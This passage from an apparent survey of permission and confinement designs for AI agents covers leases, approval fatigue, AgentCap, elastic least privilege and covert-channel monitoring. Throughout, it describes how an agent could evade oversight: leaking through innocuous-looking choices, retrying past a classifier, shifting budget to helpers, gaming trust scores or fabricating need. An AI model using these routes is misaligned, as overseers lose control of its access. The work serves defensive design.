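Single-use permissions limit how much the agent can signal through its acts by limiting how many it can take. Naming the act precisely also leaves the agent fewer options. Lampson's solution, called masking, goes further and lets the customer determine everything the program puts into the channel. If the company also fixes the minute of payment, the agent can only choose whether to pay, which carries at most one bit.

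Covert channels are harder to close. The operating system would have to make the program's use of the machine follow a pattern set by the customer, which might mean slowing the program down. Lampson thought this was possible but potentially inefficient, and suggested limiting the rate of leakage as a less demanding alternative. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

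Type systems usually leave covert channels out of their guarantees. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky and colleagues give the example of code that runs longer when a classified document has certain contents. The running time reveals one bit, even though the type checker accepts the code as pure. Their guarantees also exclude leaks through whether a program finishes. But they handle errors that interrupt a program by turning them into ordinary values that the system can keep wrapped. Miller and Shapiro set side channels aside because they analyse models of computation, not physical machines.

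Even a legitimate channel can be difficult to monitor. Suppose Pandey and colleagues' scheduling assistant can see the reasons for its user's appointments. When a certain busy period is an ordinary meeting, it offers others slot 10. When the same period is a confidential interview, it offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both cases, so neither offer looks wrong, but anyone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview. Pandey and colleagues' rule against such leaks compares any two runs *t* and *t*′:

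$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t')\ \text{ and }\ D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t'))\\&\qquad\Rightarrow\ \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))\end{aligned}$$

Here low is the stated task, hi is the private information, *D* picks out the part of it that the assistant may use, and α(obs) is the relevant part of what the assistant discloses. If two cases have the same task and the same permitted information, the relevant part of the disclosure must also be the same.

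A single run can't break this rule, because it always matches itself. So a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any run, and it misses every leak of this kind, however intelligent it is. Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to check the assistant's actions one by one. Eight approved the leaking runs every time, and the ninth objected in 3 of 30 trials. When the models received both runs together, eight caught the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17.

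An auditor can therefore test an agent by changing only the private detail and comparing the results. But agents' behaviour usually varies from run to run, so the auditor needs many comparisons, and these provide statistical evidence rather than proof. Pandey and colleagues found no such leak in 80 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a result compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7%.

### Whether capabilities can confine a program

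A leak is worse if it can carry permissions as well as information. In 1984, Boebert argued that a pure capability system can't prevent such leaks. In Boebert's example, Alice and Bob are programs with low and high clearance, respectively. Bob may read a low-security file but not write to it, which is supposed to keep secrets from programs with low clearance. Alice can write to the file and stores a copy of that write capability in it. Bob reads the file, gets the capability, and can now write secrets where Alice can read them. Later researchers cited this as evidence that capability systems can't confine programs.

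Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems treat sending data and sending capabilities as separate operations, so Bob can read the file's text but can't take a capability out of it. Because programs can pass access only along existing connections, a company can also stop Alice from sharing her access with Bob by not connecting them. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that systems with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce confinement.

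They agree with Boebert about systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, although designers have found ways to protect some of these systems. This matters for AI agents because online services commonly use such strings as credentials. If an agent writes its token into a message, a ledger still prevents a second use, but the recipient could be the one to use it. Tying the token to the agent's identity would prevent that, but the agent could still use the token at the recipient's request. To prevent this too, the company has to cut the connection between the two or limit what the token can do.

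### Closed and open settings

Miller and Shapiro use a pocket calculator to explain what confinement requires. A customer can safely enter private figures into a calculator from an untrusted maker, because no wires come out of the box. With software, the customer can do the equivalent by starting a fresh copy of the maker's code and connecting it only to chosen resources. If the maker offers the calculator as a website instead, the customer can't tell what it is connected to. Miller and Shapiro don't claim to confine anything a customer gives to such an "uncontrolled subject".

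In a closed setting, the company starts every program itself and knows all the connections. The internet and ordinary markets are open, because most of the other participants are outside the company's control. The repairs work much better in the closed setting:

| Source of lasting power | Closed, well-described setting | Internet or market |
|---|---|---|
| Things the agent creates | The company owns them and can delete them | Debts, contracts and published material can outlast the task |
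| Knowledge | The company can withhold it or erase the agent's memory | Outsiders can keep copies |
| Other actors | One account can cover every agent | Outsiders' actions are missing from the account |
| Side channels | The company can limit the rate of leakage, but rarely to zero | Unknown observers make the rate hard to limit |

A fully closed setting isn't much use, since somebody eventually has to read the agent's report or act on its results. This opens the setting, because the reader remembers the report and may trust the agent more next time. The company can limit this influence by restricting the report to a fixed form, such as a list of amounts, or by having somebody check it against other records.

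The company can also deal with outsiders in a setting it controls. Miller and Shapiro describe an "arena" whose owner sets the terms of entry, and which outsiders join by sending in a program to represent them. A company could run such an arena for suppliers' bids, where each supplier's program can submit a price but can't send the agent private messages. The owner can restrict outsiders' access, but it can't remove rights they already have. Once the winning supplier has shipped the goods, the company still has to pay, even if the agent's tokens have all expired.

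## Long-running work and the cost of asking again

An agent that pays one invoice needs only one single-use token, but an agent that watches a company's bank account for fraud never finishes, so the issuer has to keep making new tokens for it. If a person approves each one, that person will probably soon stop reading the requests. If a program approves them automatically, the agent in effect has a standing permission again.

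### Work that needs more than one act

Monitoring is the clearest case. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer. These agents run in an endless loop, waiting for a message, a scheduled job or a periodic signal, and they hold keys and account logins so that they can act when one arrives. A single-use token for reading the mailbox would let such an agent check the mail only once. The agent could instead have a standing permission to watch and a single-use permission for each action it takes in response. But even a standing read-only permission would give it a steady supply of information.

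Scheduled jobs are easier because the issuer knows the schedule. If an agent pays for a subscription on the first of each month, the issuer can create one token a month. Checking that the approval still holds is harder. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that an agent may no longer have permission today for an action scheduled last week. If the company cancels the subscription in June, the issuer shouldn't create July's token.

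On a long software project, an agent often discovers what it needs only as it works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. Its next task, fixing a failing build, requires it to change code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A common shortcut is a login token that covers every repository the user can reach, which gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. Asking for permission each time, however, interrupts the work. Claude Code's default settings used to require approval for every file change and command, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that a user couldn't start a large task and walk away.

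In an emergency, a delay can do more harm than a mistake. An agent that detects a break-in at 3 a.m. may need to stop all payments before anyone wakes up. Schrock's draft standard lets a company give such an agent permission to freeze new actions but not to restart them. The permission has an expiry date and a fixed number of uses, so a faulty agent can't keep triggering freezes. This works because freezing actions rarely gives an agent new access. It doesn't help when the emergency requires new access, such as when the agent must log in to a failing server to repair it.

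### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 240 actions an hour and a person needs five seconds to approve each one. Approvals then take 20 minutes of that person's time for every hour the agent works. Three agents would occupy the person fully, with no time left to look anything up.

The company could issue leases instead. A lease is a permission with a limit on time, number of uses or both, which the issuer may renew. If each approval covers *n* actions, the person spends 20/*n* minutes per agent-hour:

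| Actions per approval | Approvals per agent-hour | Person's time per agent-hour | Agents that occupy one person fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 5 | 48 | 4 minutes | 15 |
| 20 | 12 | 1 minute | 60 |
| 80 | 3 | 15 seconds | 240 |

A lease of 20 actions cuts the work to one minute per agent, but each approval then allows 20 actions, which the person must judge before the agent has chosen them. That is reasonable for 20 edits to files in one folder, but much less so for 20 commands of any kind. The company could use some of the saved time to check each lease more carefully. If the person still spent 20 minutes per agent-hour, they would have 100 seconds to review each lease.

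Management researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) ask how many AI agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the answer to depend on the task, with closer and more expensive oversight for sensitive work. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four Claude Code sessions open in parallel and checks in only when necessary. At the rates in the illustration, approving every act of four agents would take 80 minutes for every hour they work. The engineer goes back to reviewing each act when the work affects other teams.

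### What people do with the requests

Five seconds is enough only if the person reads the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Hyrax reports a better measure, an Anthropic test of how well people spot dangerous commands. The testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier caught 937, or 89%. People blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

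In the illustration, an agent that asks about every action would reach 50 prompts in twelve and a half minutes. With leases of 20 actions, it would take more than four hours. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. (Anthropic used the test to support a change to its own product, so an independent repeat would be useful.)

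Some prompts also give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script.

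Users seem to take larger decisions more seriously. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts, according to Anthropic's data. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. Developers might also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates aren't fully comparable. Still, the gap is a reason to ask people fewer, bigger questions. Some agents already ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A plan limits the agent only if something then checks each action against it.

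Other users stop the questions. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. One click by a tired user can replace a series of one-time approvals with a standing permission. The study tested a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a limited area, such as one project folder. Participants granted these narrower permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with an ordinary prompt. The sample is small, but the result suggests that many people will accept a limit if it takes no extra effort.

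A sandbox can also reduce how often an agent has to ask, since it doesn't need approval for acts that can't affect anything outside the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. In the illustration, the same reduction would leave about 38 prompts an hour, which would take just over three minutes to answer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a design that needed only 0.75 prompts per ordinary task in tests with simulated approvers. It adds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

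### What commercial agents offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial products, which they tested in May and June 2026. The products tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to an automatic reviewer that the user could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval every time an action needed permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn this off. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

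Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes approved actions itself without telling the user, and in one test it created an email draft this way. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the old permissions, but those permissions were still in force when a user reopened an old session. A permission that was supposed to last for one session could therefore last as long as the app kept its history.

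Research systems were no better at letting users change or revoke permissions later. Only six of the 21 clearly allowed it, and two of those only between sessions. That is a serious gap when an agent's session runs for weeks.

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, starting on the 14th according to Mboizi's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (2026). In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands, and this rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automatic reviewers missed some excessive actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

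The reviewer's 11% miss rate matters more if the agent can keep trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents look for another route after a refusal, which is often what the user wants. If each attempt independently had an 11% chance of getting past the reviewer, an agent would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a system can stop an agent after several refusals. But an agent seeking more power could learn from each refusal what to avoid next time.

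### Three ways to issue a lease

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions, and its owner sets an outer limit on what else it can request. Everything above the baseline comes as a lease, which in their example lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent pays for its leases from a budget that refills over time. Its cost per minute is

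$$\rho=s\sum_{g} h_g\,w_g$$

where the sum covers the leases the agent currently holds. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and is higher for a lease that follows many recent requests. The factor *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, in this case untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending data out or changing things. With one of these present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses any lease that would add the third. Access that has ended still counts for the rest of the session, because the agent may remember what it read.

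Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a short simulation in which the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. To fix a failing build, the agent leases read access, adds write access once it has found the fault, and returns both when it finishes. This uses 93 units, whereas leasing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. In another scenario, the agent follows a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. It leases eight private repositories, one a minute, and doesn't have enough units left for a ninth. When it tries to publish, the issuer refuses because that would complete the forbidden combination. The budget runs out about ten minutes after the request for the ninth repository, and the agent loses all eight leases.

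The agent can see what each lease would cost, but nobody yet knows whether agents would economise. The limit on total access doesn't depend on it. Over any period of *T* minutes, let *e*(*t*) be the total weight of the leases the agent holds at time *t*, *B* its budget at the start, *r* the refill rate and Δ any extra credit from the owner. Then

$$\int_0^T e(t)\,dt\le B+rT+\Delta$$

The refill adds at most *r* a minute, the budget never falls below zero, and the agent uses at least *e* a minute because *s* and *h* are never less than 1. Parkinson and colleagues note that this limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can leak a secret in seconds. They would forbid acts that cause irreversible harm or require approval for each use.

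Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, limit the number of calls as well as the time. In their example policy, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. An agent can pass a permission to a helper, but the action and the resource must stay the same, and

$$b'\le b,\qquad e'\le e,\qquad d'<d$$

where *b* is the number of calls, *e* is the expiry time, *d* is how many more times agents can pass the permission on, and the primes mark the helper's version. This rule limits each helper separately but not the helpers' total.

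Limits on time and the number of calls weren't enough to stop planted instructions. In a staged attack, a system with only those two limits let eight calls through before its budget ran out. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls because it also checks, among other things, the purpose of a call and where its details came from. On the AgentDojo tests, it cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. These results come from a single run, concern prompt injection, and don't isolate the effect of call budgets.

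Schrock's draft describes a third kind of lease, a signed receipt that lets an agent perform any act in an approved class up to a total amount. The sample receipt allows $2,500 of spending over 24 hours, enough to pay five $500 invoices on one approval. A shared database reserves money before each purchase, and if it's unclear whether a purchase went through, the amount still counts against the limit. Any budget an agent gives a helper comes out of its own, which limits the total.

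The draft also makes the issuer decide in advance what happens to an agent's helpers if the agent's receipt is cancelled. Under "cascade" revocation, the helpers can't spend any more, while under "direct" revocation they keep what they have already received. An agent that expected to lose its access could exploit direct revocation by moving its budget to a helper first, so cascade is the safer choice against power-seeking. Schrock doesn't discuss such agents, but warns that a receipt isn't evidence that a person reviewed each purchase.

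### When renewal becomes a standing permission

If a lease allows *n* acts and the issuer renews it *k* times, the agent can perform *n*(*k* + 1) acts. With no limit on *k*, the lease controls only how often the agent has to ask. Under the weight theorem, every renewal counts as a new grant and raises the limit on the agents' total permissions.

AgentCap's one-call payment permission has this weakness. Before creating a token, the issuer checks seven conditions, including the agent's stated purpose and whether it has already obtained certain other permissions, but it doesn't count earlier payments. An agent could apparently pay the $500 invoice, give the same purpose again, and get another token.

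A refused request, however, has lasting consequences. AgentCap keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.56 after one refusal. Payments require a score of at least 0.8, so the agent can't make any until its score recovers. Each normal act closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so recovery takes 79 of them. This is a sensible way to contain an agent that has started following planted instructions. But an agent that wanted to make payments for its own reasons could perform 79 harmless acts. Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar problem with reputation scores, which an agent can inflate by accepting only easy tasks.

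Elastic least privilege has a budget, but because the budget refills, it limits the rate of access and not the total. In the example's settings, a lease to read one private repository costs 3 units a minute. If the agent renews it every hour, the surcharge for recent requests brings this to

$$3\left(1+\tfrac14\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots\right)\right)=3.25\ \text{units a minute}$$

The budget refills at 5 units a minute, so the agent could keep reading that repository forever. Write access to a public repository uses at least 9 units a minute, so the agent could hold it for at most five-ninths of the time in the long run. Parkinson and colleagues chose these settings for illustration, and an owner could lower the refill rate. But any rate high enough for permanent monitoring also allows permanent access for other purposes.

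Parkinson and colleagues also describe an open way to make a permission permanent. If an agent leases the same permission in a large enough share of its recent tasks, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. They stress that frequent use shows need, not that permanent access is safe, and they leave the decision to the owner. An agent that wanted permanent access would have a reason to request the permission in every task, and the owner might then see a convincing record of need that the agent had created.

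Schrock's receipts do not renew automatically, because each new receipt uses up a new authorisation. The company could still let a program give those authorisations, and the limit would then depend on what the program checks. The program should at least confirm that the task is still open and keep a total across all renewals.

A time limit also lets faster agents do more. At 240 actions an hour, an agent with a 20-minute write lease can make 80 changes, while one ten times as fast could make 800. Ding and colleagues describe a method that limits the number of actions instead, so the number of unauthorised actions before a revocation takes effect doesn't depend on the agent's speed. Another method ties a helper's credentials to a regular signal from its parent agent, and the credentials expire soon after the signal stops. This removes access from helpers still running after the task ends,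 but it doesn't work if the parent keeps running because it never declares the task finished.

Ding and colleagues' survey suggests that researchers have paid little attention to withdrawing permissions. Of the 435 works it covers related to agents that carry information or permissions from one session to the next, 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Only 72 address authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action, and 27 offer some way to roll back a stored item's effects. Ding and colleagues found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them during use, letting them lapse with age, or confirming that they were still valid when the agent acted. They warn that the counts describe their sample, not the whole field. But they searched specifically for work on permissions and recovery, so the sample probably overstates how common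 such work is.

### Standing permissions for low-stakes work

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, such as healthcare or critical infrastructure, agents would get access only when they need it, only for the current task, and sometimes only after a person approves. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system would cancel its permissions and those of any agents it had delegated to.

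| Design | How the agent gets more access | What limits access over time |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson and colleagues | Automatically, within the owner's outer limit | How fast the budget refills |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Automatically, if the request passes the policy | The policy and the agent's trust score |
| Schrock | With a new authorisation | Whoever gives the authorisations |
| Tomašev and colleagues, low-stakes work | It already has access | Cancellation after a warning sign |

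This division would avoid many approvals and focus people's attention where mistakes do the most harm. But reversibility is a poor guide to whether an act gives an agent lasting power, as the supplier account example showed. A company using this division would have to ask separately whether a routine act leaves behind an account, a login or useful knowledge. Many small standing permissions can also add up, and Tomašev and colleagues want companies to check their combined effect before deployment.

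### Permissions for one task at a time

A company could also approve a whole task and let a program work out which permissions it needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested this with 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description is paired with the minimum permissions the task requires, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan weighted the permissions 3, 2 or 1 according to risk, for a total of 31 across all 15. A small language model was trained on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions and tested on the other 100. Unlike most of this literature, Noyan counts misaligned agents among the threats.

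| Permissions the agent gets | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Everything its department may use | 27.9% | 2% |
| What the model predicts | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only those that both allow | 84.4% | 23% |

Limiting permissions by task removed about three times as much exposure as limiting them by department. However, the measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a system fit for real use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and have a precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needs, of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission but granted unnecessary permissions in 42%, compared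 with 23% for the small model.

The full design also bans certain combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites. These bans made no difference once the model had narrowed the list. When Noyan applied them to the departments' full lists, they blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Almost none of the blocked tasks needed both permissions, so a system that stepped in only if the agent used both would have let nearly all of them continue.

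If every task with a missing permission led to one question, a person would have to answer a question on about 23 of every 100 tasks, which is far less work than approving every act. But the agent can use each permission any number of times within a task, so the company would still need to limit how often it can perform acts such as payments. Predicting permissions from a description is also likely to be harder for a project whose needs emerge over weeks. If the agent could write the descriptions of its own subtasks, it could ask for more permissions than it needed, because the model grants whatever the description seems to justify.

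### The burden on programmers

Approvals take users' time, but programmers also have to write the types, rules and labels behind the permissions. Models have made part of this much easier. In the TACIT experiments, for instance, they usually fixed type errors within one or two attempts. But to write the policy for each area of work in AgentDojo, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to state what every tool does, which purposes justify it, and which details need protection. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used details that the policy did not protect. The rules can also conflict. A program that checks AgentCap's policies found that one of them made it impossible to delete a customer, because the permission to do so required another permission that it also ruled out.

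Models can write policies too. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap, which uses their handwritten policies, with Progent, in which the model generates a policy for each task. Both used GPT-4o and stopped about the same share of attacks. The agent completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks with AgentCap and 68.0% with Progent, because the generated policies often blocked legitimate calls whose details the model hadn't predicted. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably write better policies.

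Even with better models, somebody will still have to decide what a program should enforce. For example, budgets for model calls need a safety margin, and the cautious default in *Token Budgets* set aside several times the real cost. Refusals also need useful explanations, since agents using CapLease completed many more tasks when they were told why a call had failed. A model can draft all of this, but an agent that can approve its own draft controls its own permissions.

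Parkinson and colleagues suggest letting a model propose the labels for each tool and having an ordinary program check them against the tool's declared permissions and, where possible, its code. This check could catch a tool that is labeled as unable to send data out but can. It couldn't determine whether the company wants its agent to email a particular supplier, so a person would still have to decide that.
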